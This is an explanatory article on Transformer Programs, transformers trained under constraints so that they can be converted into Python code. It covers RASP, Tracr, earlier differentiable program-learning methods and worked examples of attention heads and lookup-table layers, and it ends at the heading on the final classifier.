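# Transformers trained to be decompiled into discrete programs

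## What does it mean to decompile a transformer?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, and computes an output for each position in it. Most current large language models are transformers. Like other neural networks, a transformer gets its behaviour from training, in which an optimisation procedure adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) until its outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down the resulting algorithm, and people can't read it directly from the weights.

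A compiler translates source code into machine code, and a decompiler recovers readable source code from machine code. Similarly, decompiling a transformer means converting a trained network into source code that computes the same function. This is hard when training is unconstrained. One approach is to restrict the network before training so that any weights it learns correspond to a program. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) introduced such networks, called Transformer Programs, and a procedure that converts each trained network into Python code. Most of the models are small, and most of the tasks are synthetic, such as sorting a string of eight symbols or checking whether brackets balance.

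### Inside a transformer

The input is a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. The network first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. In the standard design, this vector is the sum of two learned parts, one for the token's identity and one for its position. Each layer then adds something to the vector at each position. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) describes it as a type of memory that earlier layers use to pass information to later ones.

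Attention heads move information between positions. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value for that position. The dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j gives a score for the pair. A function called softmax then turns the scores for position i into positive weights that add up to one, and the head's output is the average of all the values under those weights. Leaving out a constant scaling factor:

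```
weight(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m)
output(i)    = Σ_j weight(i, j) · v_j
```

The query and key together determine which positions match, and the value is the content copied from one position to another. A layer usually has several heads, which run in parallel and add their results to the residual stream.

A feed-forward layer, also known as a multilayer perceptron (MLP), follows the heads. It passes the vector at each position separately through a small network and returns the result to the stream. Positions can therefore affect one another only through attention. At the end, a linear classifier turns the final vector at each position into scores for the possible outputs.

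### Why the weights are hard to read

The computation in an ordinary trained transformer is hard to follow because the coordinates of the residual stream have no fixed meaning. Every head can read from and write to any mixture of them. Friedman and colleagues point out that different heads may write to the same subspace, and then it is difficult to tell which component supplied the information that a later layer uses.

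A further obstacle is superposition, the ability of a network to represent, approximately, many more features than its vectors have dimensions. Two features can lie at right angles in a plane, and each can be read without interference from the other. Three features in the same plane can instead lie at 120 degrees to one another. If the second and third are both present at full strength, their sum is the negative of the first, so the vector alone does not reveal which features produced it. A network can tolerate this ambiguity when the features rarely occur together, but it makes the residual stream harder for a person to read, because each variable no longer has a separate place in it.

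### RASP, a programming language for transformers

Decompiling a transformer into code requires a programming language whose operations correspond to the transformer's parts. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced one called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language). A RASP program manipulates sequences that are all as long as the input, and it starts with two of them: `tokens`, the input itself, and `indices`, the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on.

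Element-wise operations apply a function at each position separately, as feed-forward layers do. On the input "hello", the expression `tokens if indices % 2 == 0 else "-"` keeps the letters at even positions and gives "h-l-o".

Attention splits into two operations. The first, `select`, takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a predicate, which is a condition that each key-query pair either meets or fails. It returns a selection matrix of true and false entries, with a row for each query and a column for each key. For example, with the keys [0, 1, 2], the queries [1, 2, 3] and the predicate "key is less than query", the first row selects only the first key, the second row selects the first two, and the third row selects all three. The second operation, `aggregate`, takes the selection matrix and a sequence of values, and for each row it averages the values at the selected positions.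 With the matrix above and the values [10, 20, 30], it returns [10, 15, 20]. When a row selects a single position, `aggregate` copies the value there unchanged, so a program can also use it to move letters, which can't be averaged.

RASP also has `selector_width`, which counts the positions that each row selects. If every letter selects all copies of itself, the widths for "hello" are [1, 1, 2, 2, 1], a histogram of the string. Attention averages and does not count, so Weiss and colleagues calculate the width from an average. They put a marker token at the start of the input and have every row select it along with its other matches. The marker has the value one, and every other position has the value zero. An "l" in "hello" then selects three positions, so the average is 1/3. The reciprocal is 3, and subtracting one for the marker gives a width of 2. This takes one attention head if the input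 has such a marker and two if it has none.

RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Whether one position selects another can depend only on the values at those two positions. The selected positions all get equal weight, whereas a real softmax produces graded weights.

### Reversing a string by hand

The reversal program shows how the pieces fit together. The difficulty is that no position knows at the outset how long the string is, and without the length it cannot locate its mirror image. With the definition of `length` written out, the program is:

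```
length    = 1 / aggregate(select(1, 1, ==), indicator(indices == 0))
opp_index = length - indices - 1
flip      = select(indices, opp_index, ==)
reverse   = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) trace the program on the string "abcde" in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*. The predicate in the first line compares 1 with 1, which is always true, so every position selects all five positions. The `indicator` function turns true and false into one and zero, which gives the values [1, 0, 0, 0, 0]. Their average is 0.2 at every position, and its reciprocal is 5, the length of the string.

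The second line is simple arithmetic at each position. Subtracting the position and then one from 5 gives the mirror positions [4, 3, 2, 1, 0]. The third line matches these, as queries, against the actual positions, as keys. The selection matrix, with T for true and a dot for false, has its true entries along the rising diagonal:

| Query position | Mirror position | 0: a | 1: b | 2: c | 3: d | 4: e | Token copied |
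|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | · | · | · | · | T | e |
| 1 | 3 | · | · | · | T | · | d |
| 2 | 2 | · | · | T | · | · | c |
| 3 | 1 | · | T | · | · | · | b |
| 4 | 0 | T | · | · | · | · | a |

Each row selects exactly one position, so the last line copies one token per row and returns "edcba".

This program fits a transformer with two layers and one head in each. The first head averages, the first feed-forward layer takes the reciprocal and subtracts, and the second head copies. Weiss and colleagues trained ordinary transformers of that size on strings of up to 100 tokens, and the best got 99.99% of the output tokens right. When they removed a layer, average accuracy fell from 99.9% to 23.1%, so the program's depth was a good prediction of the depth needed.

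It was less accurate as an account of what the trained network was doing. The second head's attention pattern looked just like the `flip` matrix. But the first head favoured the last position, whereas the length calculation requires attention to be spread evenly over the string. The network seems to have found the length in some other way. So even if a program is correct and the right size for a task, a network trained on that task may not run it.

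### The benchmark tasks

Weiss and colleagues wrote RASP programs for a set of small problems that have since been used to test Transformer Programs. Two of the problems involve Dyck languages, which are sets of strings of correctly balanced brackets. In these two, the output at each position is T if the string up to that point is balanced, P if it is unbalanced but further brackets could balance it, and F if no further brackets could.

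| Task | What the output contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse | The input backwards | abbc → cbba |
| Histogram | For each token, how often it occurs in the input | abbc → 1221 |
| Double histogram | For each token, how many distinct tokens occur as often as it does | abbc → 2112 |
| Sort | The tokens in alphabetical order | cbab → abbc |
| Most frequent | The distinct tokens from most to least frequent, ties broken by position | abbc → bac |
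| Dyck-1 | T, P or F at each position, with one kind of bracket |()) → PTPTF |
| Dyck-2 | The same with two kinds of bracket, which must nest correctly | ({})(} → PPPTPF |

The double histogram is the least obvious of these. In "abbc", the letters a and c each occur once, so two distinct letters share that frequency and both positions get a 2. Only b occurs twice, so its positions get a 1.

Tasks with the same name can differ in scale. Weiss and colleagues trained on sequences of up to 100 tokens and used an alphabet of 100 symbols for reversing and sorting. For their main results, Friedman and colleagues used a maximum length of 16 for the two Dyck tasks and set both the length and the vocabulary size to 8 for the other five. A high score on "sort" in the work on Transformer Programs is usually for strings this short.

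### Three directions between code and weights

One can also start from a program and produce a network. The compiler of Weiss and colleagues works out how many layers and heads a RASP program needs but produces no weights. Tracr, a compiler by Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, produces the weights too. It traces the program into a graph of operations and works out which values each variable can take. It then translates element-wise operations into feed-forward layers and each select-aggregate pair into an attention head, arranges these blocks in layers, and assembles the weight matrices. Every variable keeps its own subspace of the residual stream throughout the network, orthogonal to all the others. The resulting transformer has nothing in superposition, and its algorithm is known because a person wrote the program.

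Such networks are useful for testing interpretability tools, because researchers can compare a tool's findings with the source code. *Tracr*'s procedure is still used for this. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) compiles RASP programs this way and lists later collections of 121 and 86 programs. Smolensky and colleagues built compilers for their own language, which is based on condition-action rules. Lindner and colleagues say that Tracr will probably never produce full language models, and they treat success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement for a tool.

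They also showed how easily training can make a compiled network diverge from its source program. They took a compiled network that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x" and squeezed its 14-dimensional residual stream through a learned projection into fewer dimensions, leaving all other weights fixed. Six dimensions were enough for essentially the original performance. In an eight-dimensional version, the projection discarded the letters that the task does not need and packed the position variables into overlapping directions, which is called superposition. A compressed sorting network reached nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original, where 1 would mean the same direction. The compiled network stored each token's target position as a one-hot vector, with one coordinate for each possible position,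 while the compressed network apparently stored it as a single number. The source code no longer described the compressed network exactly, even though the training objective had explicitly rewarded agreement with the original at every layer.

Work in the opposite direction starts from an ordinary trained transformer and tries to recover a program from it. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) does this with small GPT-2-style models.

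Transformer Programs learn from data, as ordinary transformers do, but they must store each variable separately, as in Tracr, and each component is limited to a rule that code can express. This means no one has to know the algorithm in advance or reconstruct it after training.

Researchers hope that decompiling a transformer will give a complete description of it. Methods that examine a trained network from outside, such as studying its attention patterns, give what Friedman and colleagues call "partial insight", and some have turned out to be misleading. Studying the weights more closely can identify circuits, which are groups of components that produce a particular behaviour, but this takes a lot of manual work and may still go wrong. As an example, Lindner and colleagues cite the induction head, a well-known mechanism for continuing a pattern from earlier in the input. The original account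 of it had to be amended before it could adequately explain the behaviour of even small attention-only transformers.

With a Transformer Program, the Python code and the discretised network compute the same output for every possible input. Any error in the code is therefore also an error in the model, and a programmer can look for it with an ordinary debugger. This guarantee covers only networks built under the constraints, so it doesn't apply to existing language models. It also doesn't ensure that the code is easy to read, and Friedman and colleagues concede that the learned programs can be complicated and unintuitive.

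## How did earlier neural networks learn programs?

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training procedure calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. This doesn't suit programs, because their parts are discrete. An instruction is either ADD or SUBTRACT, and no small change turns one into the other. Before Transformer Programs, researchers dealt with this by replacing some discrete part of a computer with a differentiable version, in which a small change has a small effect that the training procedure can calculate. They replaced different parts, and the choice determined whether training produced readable code.

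### Networks with external memory

Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, made memory access differentiable. Their system consists of a neural network, called the controller, and a memory with a fixed number of locations, each holding a vector. An ordinary computer reads one location at a time. The Neural Turing Machine gives every location a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and reads the weighted average:

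```
read = Σ_i w(i) · M(i)
```

If two locations hold 3 and 7 and have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, reading them gives 3.4. To write, the controller partly erases each location and adds new content to it, in proportion to its weight. The controller can set the weights by comparing a key with each location's contents, much as attention does in a transformer. It can also shift the previous weights by one step, which lets it move through the memory in order.

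Graves and colleagues trained the system to copy sequences of up to 20 random vectors and then tested it on longer ones. It copied 50 vectors with very few mistakes. At length 120 it repeated one vector, which pushed everything after it one step out of place. They also tested an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step and has no separate memory, and its copies quickly got worse beyond length 20.

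The researchers then wrote pseudocode for the algorithm they believed the Neural Turing Machine had learned. The algorithm writes each input to the current location and moves forward by one, then returns to the start and reads the locations back in order. The researchers inferred this from where the controller read and wrote, so the pseudocode is a hypothesis about the network. They also tested a guess that, when sorting, the network used each item's priority to decide where to write it, and found that a linear function of the priority closely matched the observed locations. But the controller was still an ordinary neural network, and nothing converted its weights into code.

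Reed and de Freitas (2015), in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, designed a network around subroutine calls. A single LSTM runs every program. Its input includes a vector that identifies the current program, and at each step it outputs another program to call, the arguments for that call and whether to return to the caller. One such network learned 21 programs, including ones for addition and sorting.

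The Neural Programmer-Interpreter's trace for 96 + 125 looks like the log of a conventional program. ADD calls a single-digit routine, ADD1, three times. The first call adds 6 and 5, writes a 1 and calls CARRY, and another routine then moves the pointers one column to the left. However, the trace covers only one input, and the program ADD is itself a learned vector that only the LSTM can interpret. The network also learned from complete traces, so somebody needed a working algorithm before training began. With this training, a network that had learned to sort up to 20 numbers could sort much longer sequences.

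Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues (2016) object in *TerpreT* that none of these models outputs a program. What a model has learned is hidden in its neural network, and people can understand it only by looking at what the model does on particular inputs.

One possible remedy is to extract a program from the network after training. According to Gaunt and colleagues, Das and others proposed this in 1992 for recurrent networks with a stack. The result would be a pushdown automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and a stack for memory. In 2018, before they introduced RASP, Weiss and colleagues also worked on extracting automata from recurrent networks. Gaunt and colleagues instead used training to adjust the program text itself.

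### Learning the program text

TerpreT is a language for describing program-learning problems. The user writes an interpreter, which specifies how a program runs, and leaves the program blank. Each blank, such as the instruction on a certain line or the register that receives the result, has a finite number of options. A solver then fills in the blanks so that the program matches a set of input-output examples. When the solver is gradient descent, it keeps a probability for every option until training ends.

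Take a one-line program that has to turn 2 into 3. The possible instructions are INC, which adds one, DEC, which subtracts one, and ZERO, which returns zero. Each has a real-valued score, and a softmax converts the three scores into probabilities. If all the scores start at zero, the probabilities are equal. The interpreter runs all three instructions and gives each result the probability of the instruction that produced it:

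| Instruction | Result for input 2 | Probability at the start | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| INC | 3 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| DEC | 1 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| ZERO | 0 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

The loss is the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability, and that probability starts at 1/3. The gradient of the loss is −2/3 for the score of INC and +1/3 for each of the other two scores. A step of size one raises the score of INC to 2/3 and lowers the others to −1/3, which gives the probabilities in the last column. Further steps bring the probability of INC close to 1, and one can then write the line as `r = INC r`.

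In longer programs, each line passes the next line a probability for every possible value. Gaunt and colleagues keep the calculation manageable by treating the inputs to each operation as independent, which loses information. Suppose x is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and y is a copy of x. Then x + y is always even, but the method gives this a probability of one half.

### Gradient descent against constraint solvers

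A TerpreT problem can also go to solvers that don't use gradients, so Gaunt and colleagues could compare these directly with gradient descent. Z3 looks for values that satisfy a set of logical constraints. Sketch fills the gaps in a partly written program, tests the result and adds any counterexample to its list of requirements. A third solver uses integer linear programming. The benchmark had 12 tasks for four kinds of simulated machine, with 5 to 16 examples per task. The solvers other than gradient descent had four hours per task.

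Sketch solved all 12 tasks. Z3 and integer linear programming solved eight each, and gradient descent solved six, even counting only the best of many settings. These are some of the results:

| Task | Possible programs | Gradient descent: successful runs at best settings | Z3 | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invert the bits on a tape | 10^4 | 100% | 0.7 s | 3.1 s |
| Subtract one from a binary number | 10^9 | 25% | 1.6 s | 3.3 s |
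| Look up an array element (assembly code) | 10^13 | 90% | 10.5 s | 3.8 s |
| Add two bits and a carry (full adder) | 10^13 | 0% | 1.9 s | 3.5 s |
| Look up an element of a linked list (assembly code) | 10^29 | 0% | over 4 h | 16.8 s |

The array lookup and the full adder have about equally many possible programs, so the size of the search space does not explain the failures. The full adder needs only five logic gates, yet none of 2,400 gradient-descent runs found it. In a repeat of the search with five times as much training per run, three of 2,400 runs succeeded.

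To study how gradient descent gets stuck, they constructed a simpler problem, the Parity Chain. It has K binary variables in a ring. The first is fixed at 0, and every pair of neighbours must have an even sum, so all the variables have to be 0. In a ring of eight, gradient descent can stop at the following probabilities of each variable being 1:

```
0   0.5   1   1   1   0.5   0   0
```

The second variable has a 0 on one side and a 1 on the other. They pull it equally hard in opposite directions, so it stays at 0.5. The variables at 0 and 1 don't move either, because the softmax is flat at its extremes. This is a local optimum, meaning no small change improves it, although a better solution exists. This solution doesn't correspond to any program, since two of the variables have no definite value.

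Gaunt and colleagues proved that the number of such points grows exponentially with the length of the ring, to at least 2^((K−1)/2), and they often encountered these points in practice. Basic gradient descent found the solution in every run with four variables, in 53% of runs with eight, in 14% with 16 and in none with 32. Adding noise to the gradients and tuning the settings helped with rings of up to 64 variables, but nothing they tried worked for 128.

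Gradient descent was more reliable when the program had more gates and wires than it needed. NAND (the negation of AND) requires two gates and two wires in the circuit language. With exactly that many, 36% of runs succeeded, compared with 60% when there were three of each. Spare gates also helped with the full adder, whereas constraint solvers generally slow down as a problem grows. However, the solutions contain unnecessary gates, which anyone who wants readable code has to remove afterwards.

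These problems were small, with a handful of error-free examples, and the only difficulty was searching through the possible programs. Gaunt and colleagues conclude that gradient descent is the worse method for this search, but they remained interested in it because it can train a program together with other neural networks.

Bošnjak, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2016), in *Programming with a Differentiable Forth Interpreter*, did this with Forth, an existing programming language that keeps its data on stacks. The programmer writes most of the code and leaves slots for behaviour that the system has to learn. In one version of bubble sort, the programmer supplies the loops, and the slot only has to decide whether to swap two numbers. The program counter, which normally points to the current instruction, becomes a set of weights over the whole program. At each step the machine runs every instruction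 and averages the resulting states:

```
next state = Σ_i c_i · w_i(state)
```

Here c_i is the counter's weight on instruction i, and w_i(state) is the state that this instruction would produce.

After training on sequences of two or three numbers, the system sorted sequences of 64 perfectly. When it was trained on sequences of four, its accuracy at length 64 dropped to 21%. Sorting four numbers takes the simulated machine through 120 states, and training became unstable when gradients had to pass back through so many. The researchers also connected the interpreter to an LSTM that read arithmetic problems in English and trained the two together. The combined system answered 96% of them correctly. But the slots contain small neural networks, so the part of the program that the system learned is not source code.

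*Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) continues the work on learned interpreters. It represents a program as a sequence of discrete symbols, which a neural network executes one by one. The same network runs at every step, so program length can vary. The meaning of each symbol depends on that network, so a reader would still have to work out what the symbols do.

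### Logical rules and logic gates

Inductive logic programming learns rules from examples and background facts. Given a family tree and some pairs of grandparents and grandchildren, it might learn that X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of some Z and Z is a parent of Y. The rules are readable and the method needs little data, but traditional versions can't handle mislabelled examples. Evans and Grefenstette made the approach differentiable in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017). Their system attaches weights to rules and draws conclusions that can be partly true (*A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI*, 2021). Gradient descent then adjusts the weights until the conclusions fit the examples. Evans and Grefenstette report that their system tolerates errors in the training data.

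Sharifi, Wei and Fallah (2026) say in *ANDRE* that existing methods, including those that combine logic with neural networks, still struggle to scale to noisy and probabilistic data. Their system uses attention to build rules, instead of the fixed templates that many earlier systems relied on. They report that it recovers correct rules much more reliably than earlier differentiable methods, even when a moderate share of the labels is wrong.

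In *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022) trained digital circuits. Each node takes two bits, a and b, and computes one of the 16 possible functions of them, such as AND or XOR. During training, the bits become numbers between 0 and 1, and each function becomes a formula, such as a·b for AND and a + b − a·b for OR. The node outputs an average of all 16 functions, with weights from a softmax. After training, each node keeps only the function with the largest weight.

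This last step can change the output. Suppose a node puts a weight of 0.6 on AND and 0.4 on OR. For the inputs 1 and 0, the averaged output is 0.4, but once the node keeps only AND, the output is 0, and later gates receive the changed value. Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, name such discretisation errors as an obstacle to larger networks, along with vanishing gradients and the amount of computation training takes. They trace these problems to giving each of the 16 functions a separate weight. With their more compact description of a gate, the model is four times smaller and needs 8.5 times fewer training steps.

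Petersen and colleagues wanted fast networks, and their finished circuits can classify more than a million images of handwritten digits per second on one processor core. *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024) extended the method to an architecture designed for images. A trained circuit is an exact program, and any programmer knows what each gate does, but the whole circuit can still be hard to understand. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) notes that in the original design, the connections between gates are random and training never changes them. No wire has a name or an intended meaning, so a reader would have to work out what a large number of gates compute together.

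### A language designed for transformers

Transformer Programs use much the same method as TerpreT's gradient-descent solver. Friedman and colleagues train a probability distribution over discrete choices, using a relaxation called the Gumbel-softmax, and then keep the most likely option for each choice. The main difference is the language of the finished program. Differentiable Forth and TerpreT's array and list programs run on simulated machines with jumps and a pointer to the current instruction, whereas Transformer Programs are modelled on RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer.

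The Transformer has no program counter to learn because its layers always run in the same order. Unlike in the Forth sorter, gradients don't have to pass through more steps when the input gets longer, because the number of layers is fixed. The variables have names in the code, whereas the wires of a logic gate network have none.

However, the code lacks the input-dependent loops that let the Forth sorter train on three numbers and then sort 64. Training also still has to find a good set of discrete choices by gradient descent, which Friedman and colleagues acknowledge is difficult.

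## How is the network restricted so that its weights are a program?

Friedman and colleagues keep the variables separate and the rules simple by reducing most of the network to a list of choices, such as which variable a component reads and which value it searches for. Only the final classifier keeps ordinary real-valued weights.

Most variables in these networks are categorical, meaning that they take one of k discrete values, where k is the variable's cardinality. The network stores each categorical variable as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in one of its k entries and zeros in the rest. If k is 3, the value 0 becomes [1 0 0] and the value 2 becomes [0 0 1].

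### Reading and writing variables

At the input, the residual stream holds two variables at each position, the token and its position. A Transformer Program concatenates the vectors for these variables instead of adding them, so each variable keeps its own k entries. Friedman and colleagues call this a disentangled residual stream. With m variables, the vector at each position has m × k entries.

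A component selects a variable with a gate, which is a one-hot vector π with one entry for each available variable. The gate determines the component's projection matrix W, a stack of m square blocks. The block for the chosen variable is the k-by-k identity matrix I, and all the other blocks are zero:

```
W = [π_1·I ; π_2·I ; ... ; π_m·I]
```

Multiplying the vector by W copies the chosen variable and drops the others. Suppose that k is 3 and the token at position 2 has the value 1:

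```
x = [0 1 0 | 0 0 1]

gate (1, 0):   xW = [0 1 0]   the token
gate (0, 1):   xW = [0 0 1]   the position
```

The gate allows only two possible matrices, whereas an unrestricted matrix of the same size could mix the six entries in any proportions. Each attention head has three gates, which select its query, key and value variables.

To write, a component appends its output to the end of the vector:

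```
x_new = [x_old ; output]
```

Concatenating a component's output to the stream gives the same result as padding both with zeros and adding them, so this is still a residual stream in the usual sense. But nothing already in the stream changes, and each variable comes from exactly one component, so a reader can trace it to that component.

The vector gets longer with every layer. If a model has L layers with H categorical attention heads each and no other components, its final width is:

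```
width = (2 + L × H) × k
```

The 2 stands for the token and the position. With two layers, one head per layer and k = 10, the width is (2 + 2 × 1) × 10 = 40, enough for four variables.

Larger models also contain feed-forward modules and heads that count. Friedman and colleagues' best sorting model has k = 8 and three layers, each with four categorical heads, four counting heads and four feed-forward modules. By the end, the stream holds 26 categorical variables with eight entries each and 13 numerical variables with one entry each, for a total of 26 × 8 + 13 = 221 entries. The ordinary transformers in their comparison use vectors of similar size, with 256 entries, but the 221 entries divide into 39 named variables.

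Giving every output its own slot does not by itself limit what a transformer can compute. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024) analyses a transformer that also appends each head's output, and proves it equivalent to an ordinary attention-only transformer if the vector can grow with depth. In that design, a head copies the whole vector from the positions it attends to, so the width doubles at every layer even with one head per layer. A head in a Transformer Program copies a single variable and adds only k entries. Transformer Programs are therefore more limited because of the gates and the rules inside each component.

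### Categorical attention

An attention head needs a rule for which query values match which key values. RASP allows any condition as the rule, but a Transformer Program uses a table of zeros and ones called the predicate matrix. The table has a row for each of the k query values and a column for each of the k key values. Every row contains exactly one 1, so each query value matches a single key value, although several query values may match the same one.

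The head uses this table to compute a score for every pair of positions:

```
S = (x W_Q) · W_predicate · (x W_K)^T
```

The product x W_Q contains the query at each position as a one-hot vector. Multiplying it by the predicate matrix replaces each query with the key value it matches. The last multiplication compares this value with the key at every position, so S has a 1 where the two are equal and a 0 everywhere else.

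For example, suppose the query value 0 matches the key value 2, and the keys at four positions are [2, 0, 2, 1]. A position with the query 0 then gets the scores [1, 0, 1, 0].

Two positions match in this example, and in other cases none do. A head that copies a category must nevertheless end up with exactly one position, because it can't average categories. Friedman and colleagues therefore use hard attention, which puts all of a position's attention on the highest score:

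```
A_i = one-hot(argmax_j S_ij)
```

If nothing matches, the head attends to the first token in the sequence. The network does this by adding 1 − max_j S_ij to the first token's score. This amount is 1 when the row of scores contains only zeros, and 0 otherwise. In the synthetic tasks, the first token is always a start-of-sequence marker, so the head returns that marker when nothing matches.

If several positions match, the head takes the nearest, because the network multiplies each score by a factor that depends on distance. In most of the experiments, this factor falls from 1 for a neighbouring position to 1/N at a distance of N, where N is the length of the sequence. The factor for the query's own position is also 1/N, so the head selects that position only if no other position matches. For example, a query at position 5 with matches at positions 1, 4 and 5 selects position 4.

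According to Smolensky and colleagues, three gates and a predicate matrix define such a head. In the first layer, each gate selects one of two variables, which gives 2³ = 8 settings. With k = 10, each of the ten rows of the predicate matrix has a single 1 in one of ten places, which gives 10¹⁰ matrices. Together these give 80 billion possible heads, each of which can be written as a short function.

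### A worked example with letters and numbers

Friedman and colleagues illustrate the design with a two-layer model that has one categorical head per layer and no feed-forward modules. The input alternates between letters and numbers and ends with a letter. If that letter has appeared before, the model should output the number that followed it, and otherwise it should output "unknown". For example, the correct output is 1 for `a1b2b2a` and "unknown" for `d2c4a2b`.

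A letter always has the same number within a sequence, but the pairing changes from sequence to sequence. The model can't store the pairs in its weights and has to find them in the input, which makes this a simple form of in-context learning.

The vocabulary consists of four letters, four numbers, a start marker and a padding marker, and the positions run from 0 to 9. Both variables therefore have ten values, and k is 10. A causal mask prevents each position from attending to later ones. After training, the heads have these settings:

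| | Query | Key | Value | Matching rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying head (layer 1) | Position | Position | Token | Each position matches the one before it |
| Matching head (layer 2) | Token | Output of the copying head | Token | Each letter matches itself, and everything else matches the padding marker |

The copying head stores the previous token at each position, so a number's position also holds the letter before it. The matching head can then search for that letter and retrieve the number.

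For `a1b2b2a`, the start marker is at position 0 and the string occupies positions 1 to 7. The two heads produce the following:

| Position | Token | Copying head: attends to | Copying head: output | Matching head: searches for | Matching head: attends to | Matching head: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | 0 (no match) | start | padding | 0 (no match) | start |
| 1 | a | 0 | start | a | 0 (no match) | start |
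| 2 | 1 | 1 | a | padding | 0 (no match) | start |
| 3 | b | 2 | 1 | b | 0 (no match) | start |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | b | padding | 0 (no match) | start |
| 5 | b | 4 | 2 | b | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | b | padding | 0 (no match) | start |
| 7 | a | 6 | 2 | a | 2 | 1 |

For the final a, at position 7, the matching head compares "a" with the copying head's outputs at positions 0 to 6, which are start, start, a, 1, b, 2 and b. The scores are [0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0], so the head attends to position 2. The token there is 1, which is the right answer.

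The b at position 3 is the first b in the sequence. The outputs at positions 4 and 6 are both b, but the mask hides them because they come later. The head finds no match and returns the start marker, which the classifier can translate into "unknown". Without the mask, the head would have attended to position 4 and wrongly read the number 2.

This two-step mechanism is an induction head. Friedman and colleagues trained the model five times and chose the run with the lowest loss on the test set. That run answered every test example correctly. The task is very small, however. Only 66,880 different full-length inputs of this form exist, and the researchers sampled 20,000 sequences.

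"Copies the previous token" describes the copying head well, but its learned predicate matrix has one exception. In the code that Friedman and colleagues print, position 9 matches position 0 instead of position 8. This doesn't affect the matching head, because position 9 is the last one and no later position can use what the copying head stores there.

### Numerical attention

Categorical heads can't count, because they always end up with one position. To make counting possible, Friedman and colleagues add a numerical variable called `ones`, which equals 1 at every position, and a second type of head. A numerical head chooses matches with a predicate matrix in the same way, but it then adds up the values at all the matching positions:

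```
output(i) = Σ_j S_ij · var(j)
```

It doesn't apply the rules for failed searches and ties. If nothing matches, the sum is simply 0.

When the head reads `ones` as its value, the sum is the number of matches, which is what `selector_width` computes in RASP. *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) reports such a head in a trained histogram program. For an input value of 4, the head selects every position that contains a 4 and adds 1 for each.

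Tracr needs an attention layer and a feed-forward layer to turn an average into a count, whereas Friedman and colleagues build the whole operation into one head. A standard transformer doesn't have this kind of head, but it could reproduce it by combining the two layers.

Numerical heads in later layers can also add up the outputs of earlier ones. These sums are still whole numbers and have a known maximum. With inputs of up to eight tokens, a head that reads `ones` can output at most 8, and a head that adds up eight such counts can output at most 64. The maximum matters because a later component may use the count as an input, and the conversion to code requires a complete list of that component's possible inputs.

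### Feed-forward layers as lookup tables

Transformer Programs keep much of the freedom of RASP's element-wise operations but limit the number of inputs. Each feed-forward module reads two variables, both categorical or both numerical, and writes one new categorical variable. It selects its inputs with gates, passes them through a small neural network f and keeps only the largest output:

```
z = one-hot(argmax f(x W_in))
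```

The weights inside f can be any real numbers, and nobody has to interpret them, because a lookup table can replace f. The two categorical inputs have k values each, so one can build the table by running f on all k² combinations. The table has 64 rows for k = 8 and 256 rows for k = 16. With a third input, the table for k = 16 would have 4,096 rows.

With numerical inputs, the size of the table depends on how many values each input can take. Two counts from 0 to 8 have 81 combinations, and two sums from 0 to 64 have 4,225.

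One of the tables that Friedman and colleagues show comes from a program for Dyck-2, the task with two kinds of bracket. An attention head first copies the previous bracket, as in the letter-and-number example. The feed-forward module then reads the current and previous brackets and returns one of four values:

| Previous bracket | Current: ( | Current: ) | Current: { | Current: } |
|---|---|---|---|---|
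| ( | 7 | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| { | 7 | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| ) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| } | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The value 13 marks `(}` and `{)`, which always make a string invalid because the closing bracket doesn't match the one just opened. A head in the next layer attends to 13 and copies it to later positions, where the string must also be invalid. The value 7 marks two opening brackets in a row. The values 0 and 4 are harder to interpret. For example, 0 covers the correct pairs `()` and `{}`, but also `)(`, `}(` and `}{`. The numbers are only labels, so a reader has to work out their meaning from the table and the components that use them.

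A table can also do arithmetic. RASP's program for reversing a string finds the length by taking the reciprocal of an average, but Transformer Programs have neither averages nor fractions. Friedman and colleagues give a version that needs neither. The input has a marker at each end, so in "abcd" the letters are at positions 1 to 4 and the end marker is at position 5. In the first layer, every token matches the end marker, and the head copies the marker's position, 5. The feed-forward module then looks up 5 minus the current position, which gives 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the four letters. In the second layer, a head matches these numbers with the tokens' positions and copies the tokens, which produces "dcba". A two-layer network with one head per layer can therefore reverse strings under these constraints, though training may not find this solution.

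For natural language, where the vocabulary is too large for one-hot vectors, the network represents each word with several learned categorical variables. The heads and tables work in the same way.

### The final classifier

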